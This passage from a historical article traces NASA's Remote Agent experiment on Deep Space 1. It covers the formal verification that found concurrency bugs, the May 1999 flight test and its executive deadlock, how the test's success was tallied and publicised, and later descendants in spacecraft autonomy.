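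The researchers checked two requirements. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked property failed, every task that relied on it had to stop. They found five errors. One made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. Another violated the first requirement. If the daemon interrupted a task just as it was about to release a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in the table. The developers had protected all the surrounding code against such an interruption, but not the release itself.

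The other three errors broke the rule about failed properties, and one of these had the same pattern as the flight error. The daemon waited if the lock table showed no problem and the event counters had not changed. If a property failed after these checks but before the wait began, the daemon missed the signal and the failure went undetected. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section, which would also have prevented the deadlock in flight.

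The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors. The 1999 deadlock supports their judgement, because it came from an error of the same pattern that had survived the whole test programme.

The study did not prevent the failure, because the developers wrote the faulty code after the researchers had finished. That code was in a different part of the executive, and nobody applied SPIN to it. The researchers had set out to evaluate the method, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight, and they had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole executive. The study took 12 person-weeks for 3,000 lines, so repeating it for each new piece of code would have required a lot of labor.

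### The weekend exercise in 1999

That effort led the Ames group to develop Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into SPIN's language. The flight failure gave the group a chance to use it. By Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent's developers had found the error using data from the spacecraft. They gave the group the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it.

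The group gave itself until Monday and divided into two teams. One read the code and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday it passed them to the other team, explaining how the code worked but not where it suspected a bug. The second team spent most of its time understanding the Lisp, then wrote a short Java model by hand. It kept the number of states small by having the model's event counter go only from 0 to 2 before starting again. By Sunday morning Java PathFinder and SPIN had reported a deadlock, which proved to be the one that had occurred in flight.

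This is limited evidence that model checking would have caught the error before launch, because the group knew there was an error to find and had heard that the failure involved messages between the planner and the executive. Members of both teams also noticed that the code resembled the 1997 error, so the attempt to keep the second team uninformed only partly worked. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance greatly helped narrow the search. People found the likely location by reading the code, and the model checker then proved that the code could deadlock there. The 1997 study is better evidence for the method, because nobody had a failure to explain then.

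Visser and colleagues later showed that a simpler tool could also have pointed to the faulty line. Their race detector runs a program once and records which locks each task holds when it uses shared data. If no single lock protects every use, the tool prints a warning, even if nothing went wrong in that run. On the Java model, it immediately flagged the unprotected read of the event counter. Such warnings don't show what harm could follow, and some are false alarms, so a programmer would still have had to work out that the line could stop the executive.

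### What a clean result would have meant

If someone had checked the new code in 1998 with an accurate model of the two tasks, SPIN would almost certainly have found the deadlock. The deadlock involves only a few steps, and SPIN checks for deadlocks by default. But a check that found no errors would not have guaranteed that the executive had none. Pecheur describes model checking as a way of proving systems wrong rather than right. Its results apply to the model, and a requirement that holds for a model with four components may fail with five. The researchers in 1997 simplified the Lisp by hand, without proving that their model preserved all its errors, and they accepted that they might have missed some. The errors they did find were all in the real program.

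The whole Remote Agent could not have been checked this way either. The number of states grows exponentially with a program's size, and the planner and Livingstone used data structures far too large for an exhaustive search. Pecheur therefore recommends model checking to find errors in how concurrent tasks interact, and conventional tests for details that a model leaves out, such as whether two programs agree on the format of a message.

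Bernard and colleagues also came to favour formal checks, at least for the general-purpose engines. They admitted that the checks are expensive, but several missions could share the cost because the engines would stay the same from one spacecraft to the next.

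## The flight test of May 1999, its reception and what followed

The Deep Space 1 project asked for formal objectives from each of its 12 technologies, and the Remote Agent's were divided by component. The planner had to make plans on board, reject low-priority goals that did not fit, replan after a fault, have the next plan ready when the current one ended, and accept changed goals from Earth. The executive had to carry out plans made on board or on the ground, keep the spacecraft in required states despite failures, recognise when a plan had failed, and accept individual commands. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had taken effect, diagnose and repair faults, and accept corrections from controllers. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) adds the less technical aim of making spacecraft engineers familiar with such software and reducing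 the risk they saw in it.

The team also wanted to demonstrate the different degrees of delegation, which Bernard and colleagues divide into six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What people prepare on the ground | What happens on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single commands | The flight software obeys them without the executive |
| 2 | A command sequence | The executive runs the sequence |
| 3 | A complete plan | The executive carries out the plan |
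| 4 | A complete plan, sent as goals | The planner confirms it and passes it on |
| 5 | A plan with some goals left open | The planner completes it |
| 6 | Goals only | The planner makes the whole plan |

### From six days to two

The team planned to start at level 3 and move to level 6. In the first scenario, lasting 12 hours with the ion engine off, the executive and Livingstone would carry out a plan made on Earth, photograph asteroids, cope with a failed sensor and flip a switch on direct command. A six-day scenario would follow, with onboard planning, about four days of thrust and a change of goals from the ground partway through.

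In March 1999 the project imposed two new conditions. Deep Space 1 had to stay on course for an asteroid flyby in July, so the Remote Agent could thrust for only about 12 hours. The Remote Agent also had to leave the camera on, whereas the six-day scenario would have switched it off three times. The team responded with the compressed two-day scenario that gave the planner so much trouble in testing. One of its simulated faults, a camera switch stuck on, now lasted for the whole scenario, which kept the camera running.

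The team could not rely on equipment failing during the test, so it simulated faults by feeding the Remote Agent false sensor readings. It tried four simulated faults in flight.

| Simulated fault | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's power switch sticks on | Try again several times, then make a new plan with the camera on | 17 May |
| An electronics unit stops working | Reactivate the unit and continue | 21 May |
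| A sensor gives a wrong reading | Blame the sensor and not the device it measures | 21 May |
| A small thruster sticks closed | Switch to an attitude-control mode that does not need it | 21 May |

### A lost fortnight

The project had set aside three weeks from 10 May, including time for a second attempt. On 6 May controllers began sending the Remote Agent's files to the spacecraft. At about one kilobit per second, the main program alone needed more than ten hours. During the transfer the spacecraft detected a problem and put itself into a safe configuration. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, reported that a Deep Space Network transmission had been interrupted just beforehand. Such interruptions had never harmed a spacecraft, and nine days later the mission's engineers still did not know whether the two events were connected.

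Controllers restored normal cruise by the next afternoon. But the safe configuration had deleted a flight software change that the Remote Agent needed, and they did not finish reinstalling it until 11 May. The recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid, which left only the week of 17 May for the experiment. The project also agreed to skip the 12-hour scenario and go straight to the two-day one.

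The flight test began at level 6, without the cautious first step that the team had designed to reassure everyone. Bernard and colleagues call the decision to skip that step strong evidence that the project had come to trust the Remote Agent. Lack of time explains it at least as well, although a project with serious doubts could have cancelled the test.

### 17 and 18 May

Confirmation that the Remote Agent was running reached Earth at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The planner started work on its first plan, and the team followed its progress on a graph of search depth against the number of partial plans examined. On this graph, a search that never backtracks appears as a straight diagonal line. The plot from the previous day's ground test had stayed much closer to the diagonal, under conditions everyone believed were identical. The planner was backtracking far more in flight,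 and the team was apprehensive because they had spent the spring watching it thrash.

The planner finished a correct plan anyway. The team later found that AutoNav's file of asteroids on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem from the one in rehearsal. Rayman and the Remote Agent team both took the correct plan as proof that the planner was robust. It was robust for this one plan, but the mismatch was also a lapse in preparation. More awkwardly, the planner's builders could not tell for a while whether its behaviour was harmless.

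The camera fault came next, and the Remote Agent responded as it had on the ground. Its second plan allowed for the extra power the camera would use. While out of contact with Earth, the software turned the spacecraft to each asteroid in the plan and took all the pictures. It then turned the spacecraft to the thrusting direction and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team noticed that the engine had not shut down when it should have, because two tasks in the executive had deadlocked. Telemetry showed that the Remote Agent was still running and had not abandoned its plan, which ruled out several explanations. The spacecraft was in no danger, so controllers sent commands to inspect the program before doing anything that might disturb the evidence. They ended the run that afternoon. According to Rayman, the engine stopped because of a back-up command that the Remote Agent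 had issued when it started the thrust. The team estimated that it had met 70% of its objectives.

### Debugging from Earth

Ron Garret described the inspection to CoRecursive. Lisp programs can include a prompt at which a programmer types an expression and gets back a result, and the Remote Agent had one. The team agreed on a batch of expressions, several layers of management approved it, and an operator sent it through the Deep Space Network. The team first requested a list of the running processes and what each was waiting for. The list showed one process waiting for something that should already have happened, and Garret says the cause was then almost immediately obvious. He blamed himself. The executive's language was meant to make such errors impossible, but he had not told a programmer he supervised to stay within it, and the programmer had called a lower-level Lisp function.

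Other parts of Garret's story conflict with records from the time. He recalled that the team freed the stuck program by sending it the missing event, and that the scenario then continued. Rayman, writing the day after, says that the run stopped on Tuesday and that the bug would remain in any further test. The blog post *Very Remote Debugging* quotes a 2002 article in which Garret credits the Lisp prompt with "finding and fixing the problem". The prompt did help the team find the bug, and they wrote a correction within hours, but they never installed it on the spacecraft.

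### The second run

Overnight the team designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining 30% of the objectives and tested it with the code correction in about ten hours. At a meeting on Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the correction because the changed code needed more testing. The managers judged from the ground tests that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. Those tests alone were weak evidence, since they had not revealed the problem before Tuesday's failure. But the team had also prepared a procedure to meet most of the objectives if the program got stuck again, and a failed run would have done the mission little harm.

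The second run began on the morning of Friday 21 May. The Remote Agent dealt correctly with all three simulated faults. When it prepared to start the ion engine, however, a message confirming one of the preparatory steps was lost between the flight software and the interface program. Without the confirmation, the Remote Agent sent no further commands to the engine and went on with the rest of its plan. Its record of the engine's state was now wrong, but this did no harm. The team had known that a lost message could cause this error. Resending sensor values at intervals would have prevented it, but the developers had decided that this was beyond the scope of an experiment. They never determined why the message was lost.

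Rayman explained that the missing thrust did not matter because the Remote Agent had already started the engine during Monday's run. On that basis, the team and the project counted 100% of the objectives as met. That figure means each capability on the list had worked at least once, not that either scenario ran as planned. One objective is hard to account for even so, because it required the executive to carry out a plan made on the ground. This was the main task of the 12-hour scenario, which never flew, and the accounts of the flight by Bernard and colleagues and by Nayak and colleagues describe only plans made on board.

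### How long and how far

Later descriptions of the flight differ on how long the test lasted. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) has the best count, 29 hours from Monday morning and six on Friday, or 35 in all. That total includes time after the executive had stopped issuing commands, which happened by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 20 hours after the start. The Remote Agent was therefore in working control for at most about 26 hours. A JPL status report of 19 May, reprinted in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), gives "nearly one day" for the first run. JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated On Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* (1999), from August, gives "over three days" for the whole test. The two runs fell within one working week, which may explain the longer figures.

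Rayman's log puts the spacecraft 120 million kilometres from Earth on 17 May and 126 million in his entry of 23 May, with a radio round trip of 13 to 14 minutes. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk at Google, Garret (2012) gave the distance as 60 million miles and the round trip as 45 minutes. He told CoRecursive that they were 150 million miles and an hour. In both cases the distance and time are inconsistent, since radio waves would make those round trips in about 11 and 27 minutes respectively. Garret warned that his memory of the details was fuzzy.

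### HAL, the award and the operators

NASA publicised the test as it happened. A program e-mailed plain-English descriptions of events on the spacecraft to 2,000 subscribers, and a web page displayed the current plan. The team had built these tools for a run without software errors, so the tools did not accurately report the errors that occurred.

Remote Agent drew comparisons with HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The news site SpaceDaily used HAL in several headlines, including *Truckin' With Hal In Deep Space* (1999), but the text underneath was Rayman's own log. Rayman himself wrote that the test had ended amid many references to HAL and *Star Trek*, and he thanked the Daystrom Institute, a fictional research centre from *Star Trek*.

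JPL's June announcement presented the failure as part of the success. It described the Remote Agent as able to diagnose its own problems, and quoted Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, as saying that it had provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. This is misleading. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive's program, so it could not have diagnosed the deadlock. People diagnosed it from telemetry and the responses to their commands.

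In August the Remote Agent shared NASA's 1999 Software of the Year award with Genoa, a program for predicting how materials age and fail. The judges assessed 50 entries for innovation, impact and usability. The award announcement called the Remote Agent a precursor of "self-aware" robots, but Douglas Bernard told the trade journalist John McHale that it could not learn or replace a human, and that NASA's leaders were not ready to give a program complete control of an expensive spacecraft.

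Deep Space 1's operators had been least comfortable with the planner. To reassure them, the team ran an identical planner on the ground and issued a file of predicted events, so that the right specialists could be at their desks. It also held two dress rehearsals. Bernard and colleagues admit that when the flight planner then departed from the prediction, the team felt the same discomfort it had been trying to ease in the operators.

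They answer that nobody had tested that particular combination of pictures, but that the planner's way of achieving each picture on its own had been thoroughly tested, so confidence in the parts can add up to confidence in the whole. The planner's test history counts against this, because its worst failures in the spring of 1999 came from combinations of conditions that were harmless separately.

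### Was it the first?

By August JPL had dropped the word "primary" from its claim and was calling the Remote Agent the first artificial intelligence software in history to command a spacecraft. The best counterexample was AutoNav, on Deep Space 1 itself. JPL had mentioned in its original announcement that the ion engine had already run for more than 73 days, mostly under AutoNav's control.

AutoNav calculated the spacecraft's position and also controlled its engine. According to Rayman and colleagues, it chose the thrust level from estimates of the available power, started and stopped the engine, and had the attitude-control system point the spacecraft in the right direction. It updated the thrust level and direction every 12 hours. It could also determine that the spacecraft needed a course correction, then design and carry out the manoeuvre. All this was part of the real mission, and AutoNav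 had been working since just after launch.

The case for calling the Remote Agent a first has to rest on the kind of control it had. AutoNav did one specialised job during periods set by a conventional command sequence. The Remote Agent coordinated the activities of several subsystems, wrote the schedule itself and replaced it when a fault made it useless. Bernard and colleagues make a narrower claim than the press releases, saying that they knew of no other autonomous system in operation that included an onboard planner and scheduler. It is fair to call the Remote Agent the first system to plan its own activities from goals aboard a spacecraft, provided one adds that it commanded only some of the subsystems. Every hardware fault it handled was simulated, and it repaired neither of the two real software failures it encountered, the deadlock and the lost message.

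There is also better evidence that AutoNav saved work than that the Remote Agent did. After the asteroid flyby, the spacecraft's star tracker failed and AutoNav could no longer run the engine. In Nextgov's *All systems go for NASA tech* (2002), Rayman recalled that controllers then had to do the job from the ground, with "much more intensive work on our part". The Remote Agent never ran long enough for such a comparison, and its developers watched it around the clock whenever it ran.

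### After Deep Space 1

In 2000 the team expected to fly again soon. It had already rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++ and planned to rewrite the executive in C. Garret, quoted by Lemonodor (2002), said that the Remote Agent's demotion to an experiment had been "pretty much the end of Lisp at JPL". NASA planned to test the improved Livingstone on two experimental space planes, the X-34 and the X-37. Other groups were evaluating the Remote Agent for Deep Space 3, a pair or trio of spacecraft that would observe in formation, and for making propellant on a 2003 Mars lander.

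None of the four plans led to a flight for NASA. The agency cancelled the X-34 in 2001 before its first powered flight and transferred the X-37 to the Defense Department's research agency in 2004. It cancelled Deep Space 3 before launch. After losing two Mars spacecraft in late 1999, it dropped the 2003 lander and sent the rovers Spirit and Opportunity instead.

In 2012, Garret called the flight experiment a technological success and a "political disaster", and blamed it for NASA not having flown an autonomous mission since. The fate of those four projects is poor support for his claim, because each ended for its own reasons. He also overlooked NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. Livingstone's successor, Livingstone 2, ran aboard it in 2004, but only as another experiment. JPL's Autonomous Sciencecraft software also began as a test on the satellite, but then ran its observations routinely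 until the mission ended in 2017. The software looked for events such as volcanic eruptions in the satellite's images and replanned later observations to follow them up. Onboard planning therefore did reach regular use, although the planner, CASPER, came from a separate line of work at JPL.

The most important descendant of the Remote Agent's planner was MAPGEN, a ground program that the operators of Spirit and Opportunity used from 2004 to plan each day's activities. MAPGEN was based on a successor to the Deep Space 1 planner and used the same kind of timelines and constraints to keep plans within the rules. People could rearrange the plans and approved them before anything went to Mars, so the rovers did not follow plans without human review, the feature that had worried operators in 1999.

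The Remote Agent reasoned from descriptions that engineers had written, while recent work mostly uses models trained on data. In a 2025 test by JPL and two companies, a small satellite called CogniSAT-6 looked ahead along its path, used a trained program to recognise clouds, and decided within about 90 seconds where to point its camera. Nobody on Earth approved the choice, but it was a much smaller one than a two-day plan like the Remote Agent's. In December 2025 the Mars rover Perseverance drove two routes that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model, had laid out from orbital images. Claude worked on Earth and had no authority to command the rover, and JPL's engineers checked the commands in simulation before sending them. The Remote Agent, by contrast, sent its commands directly to the flight software.
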